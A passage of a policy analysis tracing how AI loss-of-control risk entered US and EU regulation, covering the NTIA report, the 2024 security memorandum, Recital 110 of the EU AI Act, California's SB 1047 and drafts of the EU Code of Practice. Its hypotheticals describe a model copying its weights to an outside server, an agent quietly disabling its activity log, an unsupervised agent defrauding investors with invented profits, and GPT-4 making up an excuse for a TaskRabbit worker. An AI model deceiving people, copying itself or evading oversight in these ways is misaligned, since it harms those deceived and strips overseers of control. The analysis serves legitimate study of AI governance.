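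In the endnote, NTIA reasoned that harm from loss of control would probably require abilities beyond those of known systems, and wider access to tools and resources than developers then allowed. It added that AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks independently. NTIA conceded that open models complicate the matter because people can remove their safeguards and run them with more permissions than the developer intended, but it concluded that it could not yet "meaningfully discuss these risks in greater depth". Its chapter on public safety covers weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of control.

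This was a defensible judgement about the agents of mid-2024, but NTIA did not apply the same standard to the other risks. It analysed the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons over several pages, even though it wrote that no existing model gave people more help with them than they could get from the internet. One difference is that researchers could already study whether a chatbot helps a novice with biology, whereas a study of escape would have needed agents capable of attempting one.

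NTIA recommended that the government monitor open models and keep the option of restricting them later. It wanted a portfolio of risk cases, "including unlikely risks", each with warning signs and thresholds for action. Loss of control could have been one of these cases, but the worked example in the appendix concerns a person building a weapon. NTIA also acknowledged that evidence of a danger might appear only after developers had released the models. That is a particular problem for loss of control, which by definition may be impossible to reverse.

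### The National Security Memorandum, October 2024

The order also led to a plan for the military and intelligence agencies, the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Its section on managing AI risks uses the term "system autonomy" for this concern and does not repeat the order's phrase about evading human control. The AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, was to test models before release on system autonomy, cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

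The institute was to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, if companies cooperated. The tests would include checking whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether it could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. The word "malicious" narrows the first test. It fits a model that runs a hacking campaign for a criminal, but an agent that hides its actions to finish an ordinary task may weaken its overseers' control without malice.

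The section covered weapons and cyber risks in more detail than autonomy. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests for cyber threats, and the Energy Department had the same time to work on tests for nuclear and radiological threats. Several agencies were to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats. The section included no comparable programme for autonomy. It also required the institute to write guidance for developers on measuring a model's usefulness for biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but included no such requirement for deception or self-replication.

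Each of the order's successors kept some of the control clause. BIS kept the definition but dropped self-replication from the binding text, NTIA mentioned the subject only in an endnote, and the memorandum made it a topic for voluntary tests.

### Revocation

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports, the interim thresholds, and the definition that gave the control clause its legal effect. The permanent rule was not yet in place to replace them. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry based on a November copy, still listed the rule as a proposal, and the rule cited the revoked order as part of its authority.

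The Defense Production Act remained in force, and so did the older order that delegated its information-gathering powers to the Commerce Department. A later administration could therefore send out a similar survey without asking Congress. The revocation did not by itself cancel the memorandum, but the memorandum's deadline for the first model tests fell in April 2025, after Trump had ordered a new AI policy.

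Few companies lost an obligation that day because the threshold was so high, but models were approaching it. If training computation had kept doubling every ten months, as Scharre described, it would have grown from GPT-4's reported level to 10^26 operations in about 23 months. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, models would have crossed the threshold around February 2025.

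## The EU AI Act: how self-replication and alignment entered a recital

European legislators were still negotiating the AI Act when Biden signed his order in October 2023. The rules for general-purpose models that they agreed in December have outlasted the order because they are part of an EU regulation, which binds companies directly and which a new government cannot revoke on its first day. The Act mentions models that replicate themselves only in Recital 110. The articles, which impose the duties, use the broader term "systemic risk". The negotiators settled on this division in about the last two months of a process that lasted nearly three years.

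### Two approaches to general-purpose models

The Act needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Each first settled its own version, and negotiators then reconciled the two in closed meetings with the Commission, called trilogues.

The Council adopted its version on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT's launch. Its new Article 4b covered general-purpose AI systems that companies might use for a high-risk purpose, such as scoring loan applicants, and let the Commission adapt the Act's high-risk requirements to them later. The risks it addressed were mainly to health, safety and fundamental rights, and came from the eventual use. The Council did not name any danger from the model itself.

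The Parliament voted on its version on 14 June 2023, after the public had been using chatbots for half a year. Its Article 28b put duties on the makers of foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* reports that the text defined these as models "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Even before anyone built the model into a product, developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI*, a commentary on the May draft, called the obligations extremely far-reaching and predicted that models such as GPT-3 would probably have to leave the market at once.

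The Parliament's list named things that a model might damage, but not how the damage would happen. A developer could have satisfied it by testing for discrimination and disinformation, without checking whether the model could copy itself. Five weeks after the vote, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test for self-replication, which neither European version of the Act mentioned.

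### France, Germany and Italy object

Negotiators held four trilogues between June and October 2023. They settled less controversial parts of the Act but only explored possible compromises on general-purpose models, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the note accompanying the final text.

In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on foundation models. In a joint paper they proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct and publish documentation on each model, with no sanctions at first. They argued that the risks come from how people apply AI, so the Act should regulate applications. France and Germany also had an industrial interest, since each had a start-up, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively, that hoped to compete with American developers.

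The three governments' argument is strong for most of the harms on the Parliament's list. An unfair loan refusal, for example, happens in a bank's product, and the bank and its supplier are well placed to prevent it. The argument is much weaker for self-replication, because the danger comes from the model's capabilities, whichever product contains it, and may arise before any product exists. The governments did not have to address this weakness, because neither the Council nor the Parliament had raised it.

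The dispute over general-purpose AI threatened the talks at the last minute, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Provides Final Seal Of Approval For World's First Artificial Intelligence Laws*. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the governments, tried to settle the dispute with a compromise that relied heavily on codes.

### The compromise of 28 November

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 28 November, set out the presidency's proposal to the national ambassadors. The presidency reassured them that the provisions contained "only very limited obligations". All makers of general-purpose models would have to evaluate and document their models, and those whose models carried systemic risk would have to do more.

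In financial regulation, systemic risk is the risk that one bank's failure could bring down others. The presidency used the term to mean a risk specific to the most advanced models that could seriously damage the economy or society at large, for example by endangering public health or national security. The definition did not mention control, replication or deception. The presidency singled these models out because their outputs "may not be known and understood" when developers build and release them, a reason similar to the one in the Bletchley declaration.

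A model would fall into the group if it had high-impact capabilities, meaning they matched or exceeded those of the most advanced models. The presidency proposed to presume this above 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as in Biden's order four weeks earlier. A model could also qualify through its reach, which would be presumed once 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it. The Commission could add other models after looking at their size, training cost and benchmark results.

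Makers of models with systemic risk would have to assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. They would also have to help the Commission prepare codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". The presidency did not specify which approaches it meant. The EU had taken part in both the G7 code and the Bletchley declaration, which were less than a month old. But the compromise contained no list of dangers, and the only recitals that the presidency attached to its rules for models concerned those rules' overlap with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

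The fifth and final trilogue lasted more than 37 hours, from 6 to 8 December, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The negotiators set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, higher than the Parliament had initially wanted and a tenth of the Council's figure. If the leaked estimate for GPT-4 is right, the cut from the Council's figure brought the best-known model of the time under the rules. The figure for business users became one of several criteria in an annex.

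### Where the words came from

The adopted text, as it appears in the European Commission's *Recital 110*, begins with broad harms: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, damage to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists factors that influence these risks, including the model's autonomy, its access to tools and whether its guardrails can be removed. The specific dangers come last, and the recital attributes them to others, stating that "international approaches have so far identified the need to pay attention" to them.

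The table compares the main phrases in that last part with the three earlier documents. "Verbatim" refers to the words in quotation marks.

| Phrase in Recital 110 | Bletchley declaration | G7 code | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Verbatim | Absent | Absent |
| "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Absent | Verbatim | Similar, without "training other models" |
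| "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" | Absent | Verbatim | First half only |
| "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | Biotechnology named as a field of concern | Verbatim | Nearly verbatim |
| "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Cybersecurity named as a field of concern | Verbatim | Verbatim |
| "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects" | Absent | Verbatim | Absent |

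The G7 code was clearly the main source. After the Bletchley phrase, the recital lists all seven of the G7's risks in the same order, with harmful bias and then disinformation and privacy between self-replication and the chain reaction. Both texts also contain the phrase "design acquisition", which seems to be missing a comma. So the White House wording reached EU law through the G7.

The drafters cut the G7's remark that hacking abilities can also help defenders and its mention of non-state actors in connection with weapons. In the G7 code, organisations "commit to devote attention" to the listed risks, whereas the recital presents them as findings of international bodies. European legislators could therefore include self-replication without themselves stating that it is a systemic risk, although the list opens with "in particular", which ties it to the systemic risks described just before.

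The Council gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, one day before the ministers in Seoul adopted their paragraph on models that evade human oversight. The recital therefore uses the vocabulary of autumn 2023, covering copying and misalignment but not deception of overseers or a model's propensity to escape them.

### When the list entered the text

The list is absent from the compromise of 28 November 2023. It appears as recital 60m in *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), which the law firm Schönherr circulated with a time stamp of 17:11 that day. Someone therefore added it in the intervening eight weeks, most likely in January, because the Council of the EU describes technical work that month to bring the recitals into line with the articles agreed at the last trilogue. December is also possible.

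The drafts do not show who proposed the idea. In the January draft, the recital carries the label "GSC", for the Council's General Secretariat. But a recital on online platforms that was already in the Spanish compromise has the same label, so the label probably records only the formal source of the wording. The idea could have come from a government, the Commission or the Parliament's negotiators.

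The January wording was slightly closer to the G7 code than the final version. The G7's expression "devote attention" became "pay attention", and the model's "degree of autonomy" became its "level of autonomy". The lawyer-linguists who polish EU laws before adoption probably made these changes, since the January text was still subject to their revision.

Governments had little time to study the additions. According to a news report reposted on cur.at, Belgium, which had taken over the presidency, presented the final text at a technical meeting on 24 January, and most member states kept their reservations because they had not been able to analyse it fully. The ambassadors approved it on 2 February. Until shortly before then, France and Germany had been pressing for looser rules on the most powerful models, and Italy had joined them at one point, according to *AI Act definitive text endorsed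 by EU Member States* (Banks, 2024). They obtained little, since Agence Europe's source reported few last-minute changes.

### What the articles require

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes the Act's recitals as nonbinding but clarifying. The binding rules are in the articles.

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the models.

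Under Article 51, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP, or if the Commission designates it based on the criteria in Annex XIII. The Spanish draft had mentioned only size, training cost and benchmarks, but the final annex also includes the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use, which matter most for loss of control. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it, but may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

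Article 55 sets out what the developer of such a model must do:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources;
- report serious incidents and possible corrective measures;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattacks.

None of these provisions contains the words "loss of control" or "self-replication". Alignment appears in one binding part of the Act, the annex on technical documentation, which requires developers of these models to describe any adaptations such as "alignment" and fine-tuning. Developers must therefore document alignment as an engineering technique, but no provision sets a level of alignment that they must achieve.

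Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and plans to sell access to it in Europe. In a test, the model copies its weights to a rented server when engineers ask it to. The company must decide whether this ability creates a systemic risk that it has to mitigate. Its lawyers could argue that the copying harmed nobody, so there is no negative effect on health, safety or security. The Commission could reply that harm need only be reasonably foreseeable, and cite Recital 110 as evidence that legislators had such models in mind. That would strengthen its case, but it would still have to show how the copying could lead to harm on the scale that Article 3(65) requires.

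If the company found that the model had copied itself without being asked, it would not clearly have to report this as a serious incident, because the Act defines that term by consequences such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The cybersecurity duty would help more. A neighbouring recital says that protection should cover accidental leaks, unsanctioned releases and theft, and suggests securing the weights and restricting access to them. Companies would install such measures mainly against human intruders, but the measures would also make it harder for a model to copy itself outside the company's systems.

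The Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research and development before release. Article 55 does cover risks that stem from a model's development, so a company preparing a model for sale must consider what could go wrong while developing it. But a company that keeps its most capable model only for internal use may have no duties under the Act. Kierans and colleagues warn that such models might work with wider permissions and establish themselves outside the company's systems without regulators knowing about them.

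### The criticism of "systemic risk"

In *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), the legal scholar Samuel Carey argues that the Act leaves companies and regulators without a usable idea of what they should prevent. He starts with the definition of high-impact capabilities, which is circular because a model has them if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The category therefore changes as the industry advances, and a developer planning its next model can't tell from the definition which abilities would be dangerous.

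The compute threshold is more precise, but Carey considers it arbitrary. A model trained with less computation could pose a systemic risk if someone built it into critical infrastructure, while a larger model might pose none. Developers can also shift computation from training a model to running it. About 25 models had passed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP by 2025, but that count does not show which harms the law is meant to prevent. Carey concludes that legislators have postponed the decision about risk and made uncertainty a permanent part of the law.

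Scientific opinion can change after a law adopts it. Carey recalls EU fishing rules that let small fish escape from nets to preserve stocks. Scientists later questioned catching the largest fish, because it changed which fish were left to breed. The dangers of general-purpose models are much less well understood than fish stocks were, so rules based on current knowledge may become outdated sooner.

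The criticism is fair when applied to the Act's articles, but it gives too little weight to Recital 110, which names dangers including weapons, hacking, self-replication and misalignment. The recital does not specify how likely each danger is, how much of each is acceptable, or whether all of them count as systemic risks.

Defenders of the Act can reply that such a list should not be fixed in an article, because codes of practice can add new dangers as evidence of them appears, without another vote in the Parliament and the Council. The recital's list is open-ended, and the words "so far" suggest that its drafters expected more to come. Under another recital in the January text, codes should help classify systemic risks and their sources, again taking international approaches into account. If legislators had written the 2023 list into Article 3, they would have had to amend the Act to add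 the deception and evasion that ministers described in Seoul a few months later. The Code of Practice did go further than the recital, by naming loss of control as a risk and defining it.

Carey sees this flexibility as part of the problem. Companies whose models create the risks help write the codes, along with academics and civil society groups, and Carey expects them to favour risks that engineers can measure. He notes that a draft of the Code moved risks to fundamental rights into a list for "potential consideration", while developers had to consider selected risks in every case. The same tendency may have helped loss of control gain recognition as a risk, since evaluators can test whether a model can copy itself more easily than they can measure damage to equality or democracy. It helps less with propensity, which is harder to test.

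The codes are also voluntary. A company that does not sign one may show compliance by other means, and any dispute about self-replication would then depend on Article 3(65), with the recital as a guide to its meaning. The Commission can close this gap by adopting common rules if it finds a code inadequate. Until it does, or a court rules on the question, Carey's objection applies most strongly to companies that do not sign the Code.

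## California's SB 1047: harm by a model acting with limited human oversight

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024, while EU officials were finishing the AI Act. The bill would have let California sue developers over harm a model did on its own. Both houses passed it at the end of August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Under the bill, a model's conduct counted if it would have been a crime for a human to do the same thing. California reused this test a year later in SB 53, which also covers a model that evades its developer's control.

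*Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), in the final version that both houses passed, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computation cost over $100 million. Biden's executive order used the same 10^26 figure. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, assess the model before releasing it, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", so most of their duties depended on what that term meant.

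### The definition of critical harm

The enrolled text listed four kinds of critical harm:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that "acts with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and whose conduct would be a serious enough crime if a human committed it;
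- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm done by other software to which the model had not materially contributed.

The clause on limited oversight, called the autonomy clause below, can apply even when no person is using the model as a tool, as someone usually is in cases of weapons and hacking. Legislators disagreed about how much this difference mattered. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, attributed the danger to models "in the hands of malicious actors". By June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) was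 quoting employees of AI companies who feared "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems", and it presented the bill as a response to that fear. The phrase "loss of control" never appeared in the bill's definitions or duties.

### The test borrowed from criminal law

No legislature can list every harmful thing an AI agent might do, so SB 1047 referred to the Penal Code, California's main collection of criminal offences. The code already describes the acts that the state considers wrong, and courts have long experience in interpreting it. A single reference to it could cover theft, arson and killing. The attorney general could bring only a civil action under the bill, over the developer's own failure to meet its duties, such as taking reasonable care to prevent critical harms. The bill did not make the model a criminal or the developer its accomplice.

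The test is difficult to apply because a crime usually combines an act with a state of mind. A traveller who takes someone else's suitcase from an airport carousel commits theft if she knows it isn't hers, but not if she thinks it is. Under the enrolled text, only crimes that require "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence", or helping or soliciting such a crime, counted. The text did not explain how a court should decide the state of mind of an imagined human who did what the model did.

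A court could assume the guilty state of mind, but then almost any expensive accident would qualify. If an unsupervised agent wiped a bank's records because of a faulty instruction, for example, the harm would count because a human who did the same on purpose would have committed a crime. Alternatively, the court could look for signs of intent in what the model did, as juries do with people, such as statements that its own records contradicted or attempts to hide its actions. GPT-4's written reasoning that it should make up an excuse for the TaskRabbit worker would be useful evidence. This second approach would make the state's case harder to prove, but it fits the enrolled text better because under the first the requirement of fault would exclude hardly anything.

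Gross negligence avoids part of the problem, since a court can judge it by comparing the conduct with what a careful person would have done. The problem is also smaller before release, when a developer has to assess only whether its model is capable of causing such harm.

The damage threshold excluded nearly everything that AI agents had done by 2024. An agent that emptied the savings of a thousand families at $100,000 each would have caused $100 million of losses, a fifth of the amount required. The bill did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide how many deaths were enough. The high threshold suited a bill about catastrophes and protected developers from suits over ordinary failures. But a model could also escape its developer's control entirely without causing a "critical harm" if it did little damage afterwards.

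### How the autonomy wording changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill between February and September. The table compares the first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), with the June committee amendments and the enrolled text.

| | Introduced, February | Committee amendments, June | Enrolled text |
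|---|---|---|---|
| How the model acts | "autonomously" | "autonomously" | "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| Conduct that counts, if a human did it | Any violation of the Penal Code | A serious or violent felony, by a human "with the requisite mental state" | A crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or aiding or soliciting one |
| Minimum harm | $500 million of damage | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | The same as in June |
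| Behaviour that is a safety incident | "a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", not at a user's request | Any autonomous behaviour not at a user's request, if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | The same as in June |
| What a full shutdown must stop | All copies and derivatives on computers in a person's custody, control or possession | Training, the model, and derivatives that the developer controls | Training, and only the models and derivatives that the developer controls |

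Changing "autonomously" to "limited human oversight" widened the clause. A developer could have argued that an agent was not acting autonomously if a user had given it a task and checked on it occasionally. The later wording easily covers such an agent.

The June wording narrowed the autonomy clause to offences on California's lists of serious and violent felonies, which include murder, robbery and arson but not ordinary fraud. An agent that defrauded investors of a billion dollars would therefore have fallen outside the clause. The enrolled text widened the range of crimes and covered fraud again, because fraud requires intent.

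Adding "mass casualties" filled a gap in the February version's autonomy clause. A model that killed a thousand people without supervision would have met that clause only if the damage reached $500 million, although the catch-all for comparable threats might have applied.

The bill's early versions also defined the danger as a capability "to be used" to enable harm, which describes a tool better than an agent. They counted a harm only if it would have been significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The Assembly committee pointed out that this test might exclude a stabbing spree by a robot, since the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. The committee's amendments referred instead to harm "caused or enabled" by a model, so that the definition covered harm the model itself caused.

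The same revision removed a reference to the model as an actor. The February version barred a developer from beginning training if there was an unreasonable risk that a person, "or the covered model itself", might use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. The later wording still covers harm by the model, but readers have to infer this from the word "cause".

### Full shutdown and safety incidents

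Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which the enrolled text defined as stopping the model's training and the operation of every copy or modified version under the developer's control. The developer's safety protocol had to describe when it would do this, and the developer had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

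In February the duty had covered copies on any computer in "a person's" possession, not just the developer's. Read literally, this would have required a company that published its model's weights to be able to switch off copies on other people's computers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed this implication in June and assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch".

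The revision made compliance possible but excluded the copies that matter most in a loss-of-control scenario. If a model copied itself to a server its developer could not reach, the copy would be outside the developer's control, and the bill would not require the developer to be able to stop it. The bill partly made up for this by requiring companies that operate large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's resources, but only if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. Running a single copy takes far less, so an escaped model could stay below that level.

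The reporting duty would have applied earlier, even if no one had been hurt. A developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general after learning of a safety incident, or of facts that gave it reason to believe one had occurred. Incidents counted if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm through one of several routes, including the escape of model weights, a critical failure of the controls on a model, or a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user".

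This provision was the closest the bill came to covering loss of control directly, but its wording raises a practical problem. Users usually name a goal and leave the steps to the agent, so agents constantly take steps that no user asked for. Installing software to finish a report would meet the wording about user requests. The condition about critical harm excludes such cases, but it leaves the developer to judge how dangerous an unrequested act was. A developer that saw an agent quietly switch off its activity log would have to decide whether this increased the risk of mass casualties or only of a less serious error.

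### An unsupervised agent that commits fraud

Suppose an investment firm in San Diego uses an AI agent to raise money for a property fund. The agent runs on a covered model whose developer spent $150 million on training computation. Nobody tells the agent to cheat, but it finds that people invest more when it invents past profits, and it pays early investors with later investors' money. The firm's staff read a weekly summary that the agent writes. After eight months, investors have paid in $620 million, received $150 million back as supposed returns, and lost the rest.

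The autonomy clause fits best, because the agent has built no weapon and has deceived people without attacking critical infrastructure, so the clauses on weapons and cyberattacks do not apply. Investors have lost property, and a human who took their money this way would be guilty of theft by false pretences, which requires an intent to defraud. To prove that intent, a prosecutor would stress that the true figures were available and that the defendant sent out different ones. The attorney general could make the same argument about the agent's records.

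Whether the damage reaches $500 million depends on how a court counts it. Investors paid in $620 million but had a net loss of $470 million, and the bill did not specify which figure to use. If the court used the lower one, the state could still rely on the clause covering harms of "comparable severity", under which the $30 million shortfall might not matter much.

Oversight was clearly limited here, since the staff saw only what the agent reported. The answer is less clear if an employee has to approve every payment and does so in three seconds without opening the file. The developer could argue that oversight was complete because a person was involved each time. The state would reply that someone who approves payments without checking them exercises very little oversight. The UK's rule on automated decisions addresses this case by requiring "meaningful" human involvement. SB 1047 had no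 such word, so it left open whether "limited" refers to how often people check or how well they do it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded SB 53's later phrase as "no meaningful human oversight", which settles that question but makes the clause narrower.

The word "or" creates another complication, because the bill required only that oversight or intervention be limited, not both. If the firm's director watched every message the agent sent, understood the fraud, and let it continue because the fund was growing, the autonomy clause would apply because nobody intervened, even though the director could have stopped the agent at any moment. The clause tests how much people did, rather than what they were still able to do, which is what determines loss of control. The two overlap in practice, because an unwatched agent has more opportunity to escape, but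 the clause would also cover many cases of carelessness and greed in which nobody had lost control.

Even after proving all this, the attorney general would have to show that the developer itself broke one of the bill's duties, for instance by never testing whether its model would commit fraud when left alone. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, in this case $15 million, and the state could also seek damages. The firm in San Diego did not train the model, so it would be subject to ordinary fraud and negligence law. The first invented profit might count as a safety incident, which the developer would have to report within 72 hours of learning of it, but a developer whose customer runs the agent might not find out for months.

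### The debate

Most of the industry's largest companies opposed the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047 that aims to prevent AI* reported that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed it. Wiener's main argument was that legislators had a history of waiting for technology to cause harm and regretting it afterwards, and that this time they could act first.

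That argument is strongest for harm by a model that escapes control, because shutting it down later may not be possible. Supporters also maintained that the bill required little of developers. The Assembly committee noted that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched procedures developers already claimed to follow. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, a commentary from the Brookings think tank, added that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under ordinary tort law, so the bill mostly clarified what that care involved.

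Few of the opponents' objections concerned the bill's wording on control, and the main exception was the full shutdown requirement. The California Chamber of Commerce, whose letter the Assembly committee quoted, objected that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses "over which they have no control". It argued that this would discourage companies from publishing their models. Limiting the requirement to models under the developer's control addressed the objection about shutdown, but the objection about liability still applied after the amendments. A developer that released its weights could still be sued if it had failed to take reasonable care before release and someone then modified the model and caused a critical harm.

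Advocates of open models made the same point more broadly. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that the bill would "deeply harm" academic research, small companies and the open-source community, in a statement reproduced on Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a page critical of the bill. On the same page, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, urged policymakers to ignore "fringe AI doomers". He rejected the premise that such models were dangerous, so no amendment could have satisfied him. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained to lawmakers about nonexistent standards and fragmented regulation, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024).

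Several members of Congress from California also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, both Democrats. Lofgren objected that it focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected harms that AI was already causing. Ó hÉigeartaigh had worried about the same imbalance after Bletchley. Lofgren's criticism applies to the autonomy clause, since no AI agent had then caused anything near $500 million of damage. But the legislature also addressed existing harms, sending Newsom separate bills on deepfakes, privacy and misinformation in the same session.

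Wiener conceded more on enforcement than on anything else. Earlier versions would have created a Frontier Model Division to issue guidance and receive certificates from developers. Late amendments dropped it and left enforcement to the attorney general (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Developers also no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Another change, requested by Anthropic, limited what the attorney general could do before harm occurred. The enrolled text requires actual harm or an imminent threat for the large penalties but not for injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something. The state could therefore arguably have asked a court to make a developer build a missing shutdown capability before anything went wrong, although Brookings described the change as allowing the attorney general to sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened.

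The bill's compute threshold was disputed throughout. Wiener argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with training computation, and that the largest models of early 2024, at around 10^25 operations, showed warning signs, so it was prudent to begin testing above 10^26. The Chamber replied that any such threshold would be obsolete within a year and that a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. The original bill partly addressed this by also covering models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee found that test unclear, and by June a requirement that training cost $100 million had replaced it. This made the definition easier to apply but excluded smaller models of equal ability.

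### The veto

The Chamber's point about small models became Newsom's first reason for vetoing the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* to the Senate, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might leave people with "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or worse.

He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large model. France, Germany and Italy had taken a similar view in the negotiations on the AI Act, and it fits risks such as self-replication and deception as poorly here as it did there. The criticism also leaves out the autonomy clause, which did depend on context because it applied only where people supervised the model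 loosely. But that condition affected which harms counted, while the duties to write protocols and hire auditors applied to every covered model.

Newsom's remaining reason for the veto was that he wanted a framework "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of the right method. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that safety protocols should be mandatory, and that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not. He did not mention the bill's autonomy clause, full shutdown requirement or safety incident reporting.

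In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered Newsom's veto message line by line. He objected that the bill's safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. That description is fair for the safety protocols but less so for the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, which could have stopped a product. Newsom's request for evidence was reasonable for a threshold that officials had chosen largely by looking at the size of existing models. The request was harder to meet for loss of control, because the best evidence would be an agent that had already caused serious damage without supervision.

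## The EU Code of Practice: loss of control as one of four named risks

Less than seven weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the European Commission published the first draft of a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The Code sets out rules that put the AI Act's duties for these models into practice, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the Act mentions self-replication and issues of control only in Recital 110. The final Code of 10 July 2025 made loss of control a named category of risk, which every company that signs the safety and security chapter must assess.

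Nine independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of that chapter. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards. Companies, academics and civil society groups commented on each draft. The drafters received 354 responses to the first and 336 to the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

### The category in four versions

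| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Loss of control | Loss of human oversight | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| AI that automates AI research | A separate category | Part of this category | Part of this category | One of its possible sources |
| Other named risks | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, discrimination | Cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation | The same as in March |
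| What signatories must do | Draw on the list | Treat the risk as systemic | Treat it as a selected type of systemic risk | Identify it for every model with systemic risk |

The November draft described the risk as an inability to control powerful autonomous models, according to Akin's *EU AI Act in Action*. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, found the draft's categories "largely self-explanatory", but the drafters renamed this one in December and restored the original name in March.

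The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) renamed the category "loss of human oversight". It covered an inability to "oversee and control" a model, and its examples were evading human oversight and a tendency to deceive. The new name made this concern harder to distinguish from the oversight of individual decisions under Article 14 of the Act. A bank whose employees stop reading the loan files they approve has lost human oversight of its software, but it can still switch the software off. In March the drafters restored the old name because commenters found it clearer.

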